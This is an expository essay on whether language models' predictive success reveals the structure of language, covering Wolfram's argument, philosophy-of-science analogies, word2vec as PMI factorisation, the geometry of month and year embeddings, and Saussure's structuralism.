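The models with the best results above were all trained on more than text prediction. OpenAI trained GPT-5, o1-mini and o3-mini-high with rewards for correct answers. Even Llama 2's perfect score came from its chat version, which Meta tuned using human feedback. So GPT-5's correct answers are not enough to show that the statistics of text contain those answers.

Some of that support comes from comparing models before and after tuning. A base model tends to assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. But according to Lupyan, base models seem unable to say which sentences are grammatical when asked. In his preliminary tests, they could produce an implausible sentence, such as one about a cat that barks, but struggled to produce a meaningless one. Both abilities appear after tuning on even a small set of instructions and responses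 that contains no judgements about grammar. The tuning seems to have given the models a way to use what they had already learned from text.

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that later training is effective only if the base model is large enough and has already learned from predicting language. So text prediction appears to be necessary for the success of current systems. Whether it is also sufficient may depend on the task. Sufficiency is more plausible for matching actives with passives than for long chains of reasoning, which developers reward directly.

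Later training also changes what a model's probabilities mean. Ranga and colleagues point out that tuning a model to give correct answers tends to move it away from the distribution of its source text and towards answers that score well. A tuned model may therefore be better at answering questions but less accurate as a description of how people write.

### Wolfram's argument

Stephen Wolfram published the best-known argument from success in February 2023, less than three months after the launch of ChatGPT. In *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, he reasons roughly as follows:

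1. ChatGPT writes meaningful text, often at the length of an essay.
2. It can't do this by looking up what people have written before.
3. It is a simple kind of system: a network of elements that each add, multiply and apply a threshold.
4. So language, and the thinking behind it, must be simpler than it seems.
5. So there are "laws of language" that we can hope to discover and write down.

Few people now dispute the first premise, and Wolfram supports the second with arithmetic. English has about 40,000 reasonably common words, which can form 1.6 billion pairs and over 60 trillion triples. He estimates that the web and all digitised books together contain only hundreds of billions of words, so most triples never occur in them. There are more possible 20-word passages than particles in the universe. A program that writes essays must therefore have some way of estimating the probability of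 sequences that nobody has written.

The first problem is in the third premise, where "simple" can describe either the network's design or the network after training. The design is simple, but the trained network contained 175 billion weights (nearly all of its parameters), and nobody chose them for their simplicity. A camera also has a simple design, but the things it photographs need not be simple.

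Wolfram has a better reason for his conclusion than the simplicity of the network's parts. To produce a token, the network passes numbers through about 400 layers once, in one direction. Unlike an ordinary program, it can repeat a step only by producing another token and starting again. Some computations are beyond any process this shallow. If the network can still choose sensible words, then doing so can't require a very deep computation at each step. This tells us something about language, but it only limits how hard the task is and doesn't identify any law.

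Wolfram's own experiment with balanced parentheses makes the further step to laws look doubtful. He trained a small transformer with about 400,000 weights on some ten million examples. It did well on short strings, but in one case it gave a probability of 15% to a closing parenthesis that had nothing to close, and it failed on long strings. Wolfram explains that English is easier because nearby words and other hints usually allow a good guess about what fits. But the parenthesis language has only two laws, both exact, and English may have none so neat. If English is still easier for a network, the network's success with it may come more from the many hints than from simple laws.

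Wolfram names two sets of such laws that people have long known, the rules of syntax and those of logic, and expects others that govern meaning. A "semantic grammar" would contain rules such as "objects can move". It would allow "The elephant traveled to the Moon", which is false but makes sense, and rule out "Inquisitive electrons eat blue theories for fish". He hopes to write such rules in the kind of formal language he has spent over four decades developing, which a computer can execute.

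He admits that he found little of this in ChatGPT. Its network had 175 billion weights, slightly fewer than the number of words in its training text, and he concludes that there was "rather little 'compression'" of the text. This is a problem for his argument, since a few simple laws ought to allow a great deal of compression. He answers that the network's representation is probably far from the shortest possible one.

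Later evidence favours him on this point. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 37 tokens per parameter. If each parameter holds just under ten digits, or about 33 bits, which is Wolfram's figure for ChatGPT, the model has less than one bit for each token of its training text. Shannon's estimate was about one bit per letter, and most tokens have several letters. So the model can't be storing the text even in a very efficient code. It must have kept some general patterns and discarded much of the detail, though its 405 billion parameters are still far more than a short list of laws would need. The ratio of one to one reflects the size of network the developers chose more than any property of language.

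The other concession concerns geometry. A passage of text corresponds to a path through a model's vector space, with one step for each added word. Wolfram wondered whether "semantic laws of motion" might govern such paths, as physical laws govern a planet's path. When he plotted some, he saw no obvious law, and a path of 40 steps looked to him "like a mess." He suggests that a law might appear in the right coordinates. It might, but Newman's problem arises again, because we can make almost any path look simple if we choose the coordinates after seeing it. The suggestion becomes testable only if someone fixes the coordinates first and then predicts new paths.

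Wolfram describes his conclusion at one point as a "strong suspicion", which seems about right.

### Why success need not be a miracle

His reasoning resembles a famous argument in the philosophy of science. Scientific realists hold that our best theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Similarly, one might say it would be a miracle if a network kept producing good English without having captured how English works.

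Training explains part of this success, because it adjusts the network until its predictions improve. We should therefore expect the network to predict its own training text. Bas van Fraassen, a critic of realism, argued similarly that current scientific theories are successful because researchers dropped the ones that failed. But neither kind of selection explains why the success continues in new cases. A model also predicts text that people wrote after its training ended, and the realist can reasonably ask why.

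Earth-centred astronomy shows how far such an explanation may be from the truth. For well over a thousand years, astronomers predicted the planets' positions by modelling each planet as moving on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moved along a larger circle around the Earth. Ladyman and Nefdt note that the best of these models were accurate to several significant figures. Tycho Brahe later proposed that the sun circles the Earth while the other planets circle the sun, and his model was as accurate as that of Copernicus. Predictive success alone would therefore have given scientists no reason to prefer a model with the sun at the centre.

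The old astronomers had found a genuine regularity but attributed it to the wrong body. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the epicycle reproduces an apparent motion that comes from the Earth's yearly orbit. However, a model with enough epicycles can match nearly any repeating path, so a good fit was weak evidence that the circles existed. Murphy and colleagues make this complaint about language models, which they compare to Fourier series, a mathematical relative of epicycles that can approximate almost any function. They conclude that language models are more like tools than scientific theories.

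Wolfram could reply that he claims only that laws of language exist and that the network has captured them implicitly, not that the parts of the network are those laws. The history of astronomy fits this claim better, since the planets did turn out to follow simple laws, which Kepler and Newton found. But the success of the epicycles didn't imply that such laws existed. A navigation program can predict driving times across London quite well, and nobody infers that the streets of London obey a simple law. The program works because it combines some general principles with a very large number of particular facts. A network with hundreds of billions of weights has the capacity to do the same.

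### Corpus models and thermometers

Perhaps, then, language models are good models only of their training data. Csaba Veres proposes in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* that we call them "corpus models". As Ladyman and Nefdt quote him, the models' training data "is their only resource for learning", so their biases are those of the texts developers happened to collect. A model trained mostly on American news will reflect American news, even if English in general is different.

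Ladyman and Nefdt agree that the models are very good models of corpora, but think they can also model more than that. A corpus is a sample of everything that people say and write. If a model also predicts text from outside its corpus, then to that extent it also models this larger whole, biases included. Cosmologists likewise build statistical models of telescope data, and we regard these as models of the universe, not of telescopes. Ladyman and Nefdt add that the structure of a corpus can't be completely independent of the structure of the language in which people wrote it.

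They also deny that data is a model's only resource, because developers tune models with human feedback and let them consult outside sources. This is a correct reply to Veres about systems such as GPT-4. But it doesn't help anyone argue from the models' success to the structure of language, because the feedback and outside sources are another explanation of that success. The point about samples is stronger, because it also applies to base models.

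Training a system on strings of words doesn't limit it to representing strings. Futrell and Mahowald call the view that it does the "String Statistics Strawman" and compare it to the idea that people, who learn language from sounds, can represent only patterns of sound. Researchers have to find out what a network represents by experiment rather than infer it from the form of the training data.

Ladyman and Nefdt conclude that persistent success in prediction indicates modal structure, or patterns that extend beyond the observed cases. They allow that prediction doesn't strictly imply such structure, and they treat it as a matter of degree. A table of planetary positions captures a little, if its regularities continue. Kepler's model captures more because it places Venus inside the Earth's orbit, which implies that Venus must show a full set of phases like the moon's. Newton's model captures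 still more because it includes the force that keeps the planets in orbit, though it doesn't explain how gravity travels through space. None of these models had to be complete, or to give the underlying mechanism, to capture something real.

Ladyman and Nefdt's best example is the thermometer. They cite the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, who found that people could measure temperature reliably and precisely before anyone could say with confidence what a thermometer measured. They suggest that language models might stand in a similar relation to language. The comparison is good, but a thermometer gives a single number that anybody can check against other thermometers, and it is much less clear what single quantity a language model would measure.

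Their evidence covers syntax, meaning and conversation, and it varies in quality. Tal Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. It was right 99% of the time overall, and 82% of the time when up to four distracting nouns came between the subject and the verb. But because they trained it on that task, the result shows only that a network can learn agreement, not that it will do so by predicting text. Ethan Wilcox and colleagues provide better evidence. They studied questions such as "Who did Linda say Vinesh met?", where "met" can't take another object because "who" already fills that role. Networks trained only to predict words assigned a lower probability to a word that wrongly added a second object.

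To test how networks handle meaning, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni devised an artificial language in which "jump twice" means to jump and jump again, and checked whether networks could carry out new combinations of familiar commands. Early results were mixed, but Ladyman and Nefdt report that transformers have since improved a lot on such tests. On conversation, they cite tests of whether models can identify when a person has a false belief. Models often pass, though the academic papers in their training data may describe these tests.

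The artificial language is the most telling of these because invented words and unfamiliar combinations present a model with cases in which the patterns in its corpus are of little direct use. More ordinary text may be unable to separate rival accounts of what a language model has learned, just as further data on the positions of the planets could not separate the models of Copernicus and Brahe. Galileo's observations of the phases of Venus in 1610 were similarly telling because they were a new kind of evidence. They ruled out the old arrangement in which Venus always stays between the Earth and the sun, though they did not rule out Brahe's model.

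Even complete success on such tests would not show how a model achieves it. Philip Resnik, a computational linguist, gives the example of sharks and dolphins. Both catch prey they can't see, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. In *Are Language Models Models?* (2026), he argues that language models are good candidates for tools, but that calling them models of human cognition overstates the case. Ladyman and Nefdt could accept most of this, since their claim is about the structure of language, not how people produce it. Futrell and Mahowald, who are more hopeful, reply that if dolphins had scientists who studied hunting, those scientists would learn a great deal from a shark, including which parts of the dolphins' own method a hunter can do without.

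## Embedding geometry: how word counts become shapes

Researchers can examine the vectors inside a model to find out how it succeeds. In many models, the vectors for the months of the year lie on a circle, those for historical years follow a curve, and a simple formula recovers a city's latitude and longitude from the vector for its name. These shapes look much more like mathematical structure than a list of correct answers does. For the older word vectors, we can now explain fairly exactly how these shapes arise from counts of which words occur near each other.

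### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts are a poor measure of association, because common words occur near everything. "The" probably occurs near "oculist" more often than "eyes" does. A better measure compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of that ratio:

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

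Here P(i, j) is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words in the corpus consists of i and j. The product P(i) P(j) is what that probability would be if the two words occurred independently.

Suppose a corpus contains a million pairs, each made up of a word and one of its neighbours. "Ski" is the word in 1,000 of them, and "December" is the neighbour in 2,000. By chance, we would expect the two to occur together in 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 pairs. If we find 12, the ratio of observed to expected pairs is 6, and the PMI, which is the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about 1.79. If "August" is as common as "December" but occurs with "ski" only once, the ratio is 0.5 and the PMI is about −0.69. A PMI of zero means that two words occur together as often as expected by chance. If they never occur together, the PMI is minus infinity, which causes a problem later.

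### What word2vec computes

The program word2vec learns to distinguish real word pairs from fake ones, without calculating any PMI. Each word has two vectors, one for when it is the word in a pair and one for when it is the neighbour. For every real pair in the corpus, the program makes k fake pairs by keeping the word and drawing a neighbour at random, with common words drawn more often. It estimates the probability that a pair is real as 1/(1 + e^(−w·c)), where w·c is the dot product of the word's vector and the neighbour's vector. It adjusts the vectors to improve these estimates.

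We can work out the best possible estimate for "ski" and "December". With k = 5, the pair turns up 12 times among the real pairs and about 10 times among the fakes, so the program should give it a probability of 12/22. This requires a dot product of log(12/10), or about 0.18, which is the PMI of 1.79 minus log 5. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), proved that the same holds for every pair:

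w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

So word2vec in effect searches for vectors whose dot products reproduce a table of PMI values, all lowered by the same amount. Writing a large table as the product of two smaller ones is called factorisation, and here it is implicit because the program never builds the large table.

The equation holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough, and in practice they are much too short. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary of 189,533 words gives a table of almost 36 billion cells, while two vectors of 500 numbers for each word contain only about 190 million numbers. Some cells must therefore be wrong, and the proof doesn't show what the resulting approximation looks like.

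Word2vec does something different from fitting the table by least squares, the standard method of minimising the total squared error. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a standard set of word analogies. Accuracy was 68.0% with word2vec's vectors and 8.4% with the least-squares vectors. The least-squares vectors do badly because pairs of words that hardly ever occur together have hugely negative PMI values, which dominate the fit.

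Karkada and colleagues replaced word2vec's training objective with a simpler approximation and found that it has a different target:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)]

This is the difference between the observed probability and the chance probability, divided by their average. It is close to the PMI when a pair occurs about as often as expected by chance, but it always stays between −2 and 2. For "ski" and "December" it is (12 − 2)/7, or about 1.43. A least-squares fit to this table solves 66.3% of the analogies, almost as many as word2vec.

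Least squares has the advantage that mathematicians know exactly what the best fit is. Any table of this kind is a sum of patterns called eigenmodes. Each eigenmode gives every word a score and has an overall strength, its eigenvalue λ. It adds λ times the product of two words' scores to the cell for that pair. For example, a mode with high scores for "government" and "council" raises the value in their cell. Vectors of 200 numbers can represent 200 modes, and the best fit keeps the 200 with the largest positive eigenvalues.

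Karkada and colleagues showed that training that starts from very small random numbers learns these modes one after another, strongest first. After training, a word's coordinate along each mode is its score times √λ. (Rotating all the vectors together gives an equally good solution, since it changes no distance or angle.) One can therefore calculate the geometry of the vectors from word counts and a few training settings, without any training. The theory simplifies word2vec in two ways, but word2vec itself learned very similar modes when trained on two billion tokens of Wikipedia.

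The strongest of these modes corresponded to names such as "Jones", "Scott" and "Gary", the second to words about government, and the third to words about geography, such as "located" and "road". By the hundredth mode, it was hard to see any theme. Biography, government and geography are major topics on Wikipedia, so the leading modes reflect the encyclopedia's subject matter as much as they reflect English.

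### King, man, woman and queen

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Microsoft and Google reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same, in direction and length, as the step from "king" to "queen". According to the linear representation hypothesis, which generalises this pattern, concepts correspond to directions in the space, or to small flat subspaces, so adding the same vector to different words changes the same feature of each. Much research on how language models work internally starts from this hypothesis.

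The famous sum king minus man plus woman usually gives king rather than queen. Programs that solve such analogies normally rule out the three words in the question as answers. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) allowed them, and the nearest word was the one in the position of "king" in 93% of the problems and the one in the position of "woman" in another 5%.

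Even with those words excluded, success varied from 13% to 90% across relations, and some of it did not depend on the direction of the step. Picking a noun's nearest neighbour, for example, gave the correct plural in 70% of cases. Linzen got 45% of the plurals right even when he took the step in the opposite direction.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, identified another problem. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, the steps from France to Paris and from China to Beijing will be roughly parallel. But so will the steps from France to Beijing and from China to Paris, so parallel steps alone don't show that the vectors capture which capital belongs to which country. They therefore compared correct pairs with shuffled ones, using a test set of 40 relations. They concluded that the standard analogy test is badly flawed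 but that several popular sets of word vectors do encode such relations, so the regularity is real, though weaker than the slogan suggests.

Several researchers have tried to derive linear analogies from word counts. *Analogies Explained* (2019) proves that they hold, up to certain error terms, for vectors that factorise a PMI table. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer a simpler explanation. They treat a word as a list of yes-or-no latent attributes, such as royal or not, and female or not. Their main assumption is that the attributes act independently, each multiplying the chance of two words occurring together by its own factor.

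Suppose two words of the same gender occur together 1.5 times as often as they otherwise would, and two of different gender 0.5 times as often. For royalty, let the factors be 1.8 and 0.2. "King" and "queen" differ in gender but are both royal, so they occur together 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 times as often as chance predicts. For "king" and "man", the figure is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, so each attribute makes a separate contribution to the PMI. Apart from a constant that is the same for every pair, the following vectors reproduce the whole table, with royalty as the first coordinate and gender as the second:

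| Word | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| king | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| queen | 1.05 | −0.74 |
| man | −1.05 | 0.74 |
| woman | −1.05 | −0.74 |

The four words form a rectangle, and king minus man plus woman is exactly queen. This works for any factors and any number of attributes, as long as the attributes act independently. Real attributes are not quite independent, and Korchinski and colleagues list further complications, such as words with several meanings and attributes that form hierarchies. But the analogies in their model hold even with a good deal of noise, and they also held when the researchers removed 85% of the model's vocabulary.

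The model also explains an odd finding. Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues removed every sentence that contained both members of a pair such as "king" and "queen" from a corpus, and the analogies still worked. Korchinski and colleagues did something similar with a table of Wikipedia counts and found little loss of accuracy. On their account, this is because nearly all the evidence about a word's gender comes from thousands of words other than its partner. For example, "king" occurs with "his" and "queen" with "her".

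Karkada and colleagues' 2025 work suggests why analogies work better for some relations than others. They found that a step such as the one from "going" to "went" consists of a direction shared by all verbs plus something close to random noise. A few of the strongest modes carry most of the shared direction, and many weaker modes add mostly noise. Relations with a stronger shared direction get higher analogy scores.

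### Four seasons on a circle

Yes-or-no attributes produce rectangles, but time of year isn't a yes-or-no matter. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extend the theory to continuous quantities. They begin with three findings about language models from other researchers. Days and months lie on circles, historical years and numbers lie on rippled curves, and a linear probe can read off the coordinates of places and the dates of events. (A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen property out of another model's internal vectors. A linear one only multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results.)

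Their explanation rests on an assumption they call translation symmetry. It says that how strongly two words are associated depends only on the distance between them in time or space. January and March should be associated as strongly as June and August, because both pairs are two months apart. In symbols, with x_i for the position of word i and C for some function of distance:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between x_i and x_j)

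The four seasons make a small example that one can check by hand. Let each season's association be 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

We want four vectors whose dot products are the numbers in the table. We want to know where the seasons lie relative to one another, so we centre the vectors at zero. In the table, this means subtracting 0.5, the average of every row and column, from each entry. This leaves 0.5 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbours and −0.5 for opposites.

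The numbers in the centred table are exactly the dot products of four equally spaced points on a circle with a radius of about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5). The dot product of two points on a circle is the radius squared times the cosine of the angle between them, which gives 0.5 for a point with itself, 0 for points a quarter-turn apart and −0.5 for opposite points. The seasons therefore form a circle, in the right order. The only information about the yearly cycle in the calculation is that winter is as strongly associated with autumn as with spring.

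The circle doesn't depend on these exact numbers. If neighbouring seasons have an association of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the circle keeps its size, but winter and summer rise about 0.22 above its plane and spring and autumn sink by the same amount. This bends the circle into a saddle, which still looks like a circle from above.

For the circle to be the main pattern, the table must be symmetric and the association must also fade with distance. If opposite seasons had an association of 0.5 and neighbours 0, the table would be just as symmetric, but the main pattern would separate winter and summer from spring and autumn, and the circle would be a minor feature.

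### Why the coordinates are sines and cosines

The same argument applied to the twelve months shows more clearly why waves appear. If the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are, a table of these associations stays the same when every label moves forward by one, so that January becomes February and December becomes January. Shifting one of the table's eigenmodes by a month must therefore give an eigenmode of the same strength.

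Waves that fit a whole number of times into the year behave this way. A wave with one peak a year still has one peak a year after the shift, and one can write any such wave as a mixture of a sine and a cosine. The sine and the cosine thus form a pair of equal strength, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. If θ is a month's position in the year as an angle, with 30 degrees per month, its coordinates are:

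(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, a₃ cos 3θ, …)

The sizes a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on depend on how association fades with distance. On Wikipedia it fades roughly exponentially. For exponential fading, Karkada and colleagues calculate that a_n is proportional to 1/√(1 + (πσn)²), where σ is larger when the association fades more slowly, so the slowest waves are the largest. The two strongest coordinates give the circle, and the faster waves bend it. In three dimensions the months form a saddle, which Karkada and colleagues call "Calendar Pringles".

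Historical years don't wrap around, since 2020 is not next to 1700. The modes are still waves, but they no longer fit a whole number of times into the period, and the two strongest give an open horseshoe instead of a closed circle. The theory also predicts that when any two modes are plotted against each other, the years should trace Lissajous curves, the looping paths of a point that swings from side to side at one rate and up and down at another. Karkada and colleagues found these curves in vectors made from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. The curves have small kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years don't fit the pattern.

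Maps are messier because places are not evenly spaced. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that association fades exponentially with distance and calculated the modes numerically. The strongest calculated modes vary slowly across the map, as do the strongest modes of the actual word vectors. The match is qualitative, and they chose the rate of fading by eye.

The waves also explain why linear probes can recover dates and coordinates. A weighted sum of sines can approximate a straight line, and adding more sines improves the approximation. According to the theory, the squared error for a date is inversely proportional to the number of modes the probe uses, while the squared error for a position on a map is inversely proportional to only the square root of that number. Tests on the years from 1900 to 2020 agreed with the prediction for dates. Recovering latitude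 and longitude from a language model is therefore weaker evidence of an inner map of the world than it seems, because probes can also recover them from vectors built only from word counts.

Karkada and colleagues also compared the shapes with those in Gemma 2 2B, a small modern language model from Google. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded its internal vectors. The months formed a circle and the years a curve, much as the theory predicts from counts. Some of the remaining differences come from how Gemma splits text into tokens. It splits years into separate digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 get similar vectors. For the states, the strongest mode separated two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from the others, and the researchers left that mode out of the comparison.

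A more basic problem is that the simplest version of the theory assumes a table with no negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia table has about as many negative as positive ones. The theory therefore usually gets the absolute size of the waves wrong, though it appears to get their frequencies and relative sizes right.

### Erasing the months

The circle might come from people's habit of writing months in order, as in lists and date ranges. To test whether the months' associations with each other are needed at all, Karkada and colleagues took the 144 cells of the table that pair a month with a month and set them to the value expected by chance. The abstract describes a slightly more drastic step, removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they left the text unchanged.

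Vectors long enough to reproduce the table exactly would reproduce the erased cells too, and the circle would disappear. But with a vocabulary of 25,000 words, vectors of 1,000 numbers still put the months on a circle in the right order. The dot products between these vectors were close to the erased associations.

The missing information was in the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" goes with December, and "beach" and "hurricane" go with August. Suppose four words, say "snow", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest", have the same associations with the four seasons as the seasons had with each other. Winter's associations with these words are then 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, or 0.5, 0, −0.5 and 0 after subtracting the average. Spring's become 0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The dot product of winter and spring is 0, that of winter and summer is −0.5, and that of winter with itself is 0.5. We recover the original circle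 from these dot products without using the seasons' direct associations with each other.

Real months work in a similar way. When all the months' associations with each other were missing, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the twelve months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The researchers had picked the seasonal words for their ties to the months, which made success more likely. Randomly chosen words also reduced the error, but more slowly.

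Karkada and colleagues explain this with a latent variable, the time of year. In their model, each word has a favourite time t_i and becomes more common around it:

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − t_i))

Here t is the time of year to which a passage relates, and g is a function that is highest at zero and falls off on either side. If words depend on each other only through t, then averaging over the year gives a table in which the association of two words depends only on the distance between the times of year when they are most common. The model therefore implies translation symmetry, which no longer has to be assumed. It also explains why the circle is so hard to destroy. The corresponding modes grow stronger as the time of year affects more words, whereas erasing 144 of the 625 million cells does a fixed and very small amount of damage.

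### What the shapes are evidence of

The circle of months follows from regularities in text, so it is not evidence that a model has learned anything beyond them. Someone who holds the deflationary view can accept every step of the derivation. But calling these regularities "mere co-occurrence" would be misleading, because they have a common cause. People mention skiing with December because people ski in December. The time of year is not recorded in the table of counts, but it affects the counts, and factorising the table recovers it. Other hidden variables might produce the same table, but the experiment with erased months makes it unlikely that the circle arises only because people list months in order.

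These results also stand up well to Newman's objection, because the relation between words is fixed in advance (occurring within 16 words of each other, with closer pairs counting for more), and so is the method of turning counts into coordinates. After estimating how quickly association fades, one can predict a shape, and the prediction could turn out to be wrong. For months and years, the theory also gives the coordinates in advance, which Wolfram could not do for his paths through vector space.

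It is less clear that this counts as structure *of language*. The months form a circle because the year is a cycle, and the states form a map because the United States has a geography. The derivation doesn't involve grammar. We would expect the same circle in a corpus of Finnish or Korean, and separately trained models may learn similar shapes for the same reason. The analogies are mixed. The rectangle formed by "king" and "queen" reflects gender and royalty, which are facts about people, but many of the standard analogies concern plurals and verb forms, which belong to language. Neither kind of structure is the semantic grammar that Wolfram hoped for.

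### Beyond pairs of words

All the proofs so far concern word vectors, which depend only on counts of word pairs, whereas a language model predicts the next token from everything that came before it. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the factorisation approach to this kind of training, and Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn correlations between pairs of tokens before more complicated ones. This would explain why shapes derived from pairs appear in Gemma, although a theory of pairs cannot fully explain what a language model learns.

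The word vector for "May" lies off the circle because "may" is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues had to leave it out when calculating the months' main directions. In Gemma, the same distortion remains through all the layers when the prompt is just "May", but it fades from layer to layer when the prompt says that this is a month of the year. The network uses context to distinguish the month from the verb, which a table with one row for "may" cannot do.

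Embedding geometry can come from statistics that involve three things at once, even when pairs provide no information. Yao and Xu (2025) showed this in *Probability Signature* by training small networks on sums such as 105 + 12 + 17, in which the last two numbers always lie between 11 and 20. In ordinary addition, the vectors for these ten numbers soon lined up in numerical order, because larger numbers go with larger answers. In another version, the answers wrapped around like hours on a clock, and each of the ten numbers occurred equally often with every answer and every first number. Distinguishing 11 from 20 therefore required counting how often each occurred with a first number and an answer together. A purely linear network failed to learn this task. A network with a nonlinear step learned it, and its vectors also lined up in order, though more slowly.

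Some geometry depends more on the prompt than on the meanings of words. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists of four facts and asked about one of them. A list might begin with "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth". Zhou had used lists with other names to calculate the average change in a model's internal vector when the question moves from the first fact to the second. Adding this change to the vector for the question about Petra made the model answer "amaranth". Across all such moves between the four facts, the method produced the intended answer in 84% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 54% for a Gemma model and 36% for a Llama model. Random changes of the same size almost never did. The models were finding facts by their position in the list, which corpus counts for "Freya" or "amaranth" don't include.

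Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used nonsense words. A model saw "baf", "teq", "zir" or "dru", chose left or right, and was told whether it had won money. Occasionally, all the correct answers switched without warning. Someone who works out that there are two hidden sets of rules can answer correctly for the other words after just one mistake following a switch. People did this more often than models did. In the sessions where models managed it, their internal vectors represented the hidden rule set separately from the particular word, with roughly parallel steps from one rule set to the other. This is the same pattern as king and queen, but for words with no useful history in any corpus. When Zeng and Wang trained the models' higher layers towards this geometry, these successful sessions became 2.7 times as common.

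Word counts within the prompt may still play a role here. Other researchers have found that when a prompt lists the words visited on a random walk across a grid the model isn't shown, the model's vectors for those words take on the shape of the grid. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the model does something like factorising a table of which words have followed which in the prompt so far. If they are right, the theory of word pairs applies within a single prompt as well as across a corpus. But the theory would still not explain how a network trained to predict text learned to do this calculation.

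## Meaning as an algebra of contexts: the structuralist reading

A table of words and contexts has structure besides distances and directions. Some mathematicians and philosophers treat it as an algebra in which words and contexts define each other. They trace the idea to structuralism, a school of linguistics that began with the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who died in 1913.

### Sheep, mutton and the five-franc coin

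Two of Saussure's colleagues compiled *Course in General Linguistics* (1916) from his students' notes. In it, Saussure says that a sign joins two things in the mind, a sound-image (the signifier) and a concept (the signified). He rejects the view that a language is a list of names for things. He also says the link between signifier and signified is arbitrary: an ox is "bœuf" in French and "Ochs" in German, and neither word suits the animal better.

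Saussure argues that because nothing in a word's sound ties it to its concept, the link between them must depend on the rest of the language. He compares a word to a five-franc coin. We can exchange the coin for something different, such as bread, and we can compare it with other coins. Likewise, we can exchange a word for an idea and compare it with other words, and its place among them is its value. French "mouton" can refer to the same animal as "sheep", but the two words differ in value because English has a second word, "mutton", for the meat.

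Sounds work the same way. French speakers can pronounce "r" like the "ch" in "Bach" without confusing anyone, because French doesn't have that "ch" as a separate sound. German uses both sounds, so German speakers have to keep them distinct.

Saussure concludes that "in language there are only differences without positive terms." People often quote this line without his qualification that it applies only to sounds and concepts taken separately. The pairing of the two in a sign, he says, is a positive fact. He also calls language "a type of algebra", because a grammatical fact such as German "Nacht" (night) and "Nächte" (nights) is a relation between two terms that mean nothing in isolation. He meant the algebra as a comparison and gave no operations or equations.

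### The commutation test

The Danish linguist Louis Hjelmslev turned the idea of difference into a procedure, which he summarised in *Glossematics and Contemporary Linguistic Theory* for a 1961 lecture course. He divides language into two planes, expression and content. To test whether two items on one plane are distinct units, we replace one with the other and see whether the other plane has to change. Replacing "s" with "z" turns "seal" into "zeal", so English has two units there. In Danish, the swap never changes the meaning, so the two sounds are variants of one unit. The test also works from content to expression. If we mean "she" instead of "he", we need a different word in English but not in Finnish, where "hän" covers both.

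In *The structure of meaning in language* (2023), an article for the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, the mathematicians Tai-Danae Bradley and John Terilla and the philosopher Juan Luis Gastaldi describe a version that relies only on the text. They point out that replacing "it" with "they" forces us to replace "is" with "are", while replacing "it" with "she" does not.

This test is weaker than Hjelmslev's, which requires the analyst to be able to tell already whether the meaning has changed. A program that has only text can't determine that. A typescript from his circle, *On the Preparation of a Text*, states that a string of letters "with no content attached is not suitable for linguistic analysis". So a structuralist who wants to claim word embeddings as a success has to explain how the expression plane can reveal the content plane.

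### Gastaldi's explanation

Gastaldi begins by arguing that words are similar because they can fill the same gaps, not because they occur together. "My" and "your" are similar because either can fill the gap in "_ house", although a writer can't put both there at once. "My" and "house" often occur together, but their vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.04 (1 would mean that they point in the same direction).

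On this account, a context is an expression with a gap in it, like a mathematical function without its argument. Two words are similar if they fit similar gaps, and two gaps are similar if similar words fit them. Gastaldi uses a comparison from the psychologist Thomas Landauer to show why these definitions need not be circular, even though each relies on the other. We can't find A and B from either A + 2B = 8 or A + B = 5 alone, but together the equations give A = 2 and B = 3. A table of words and contexts is a very large system of this kind.

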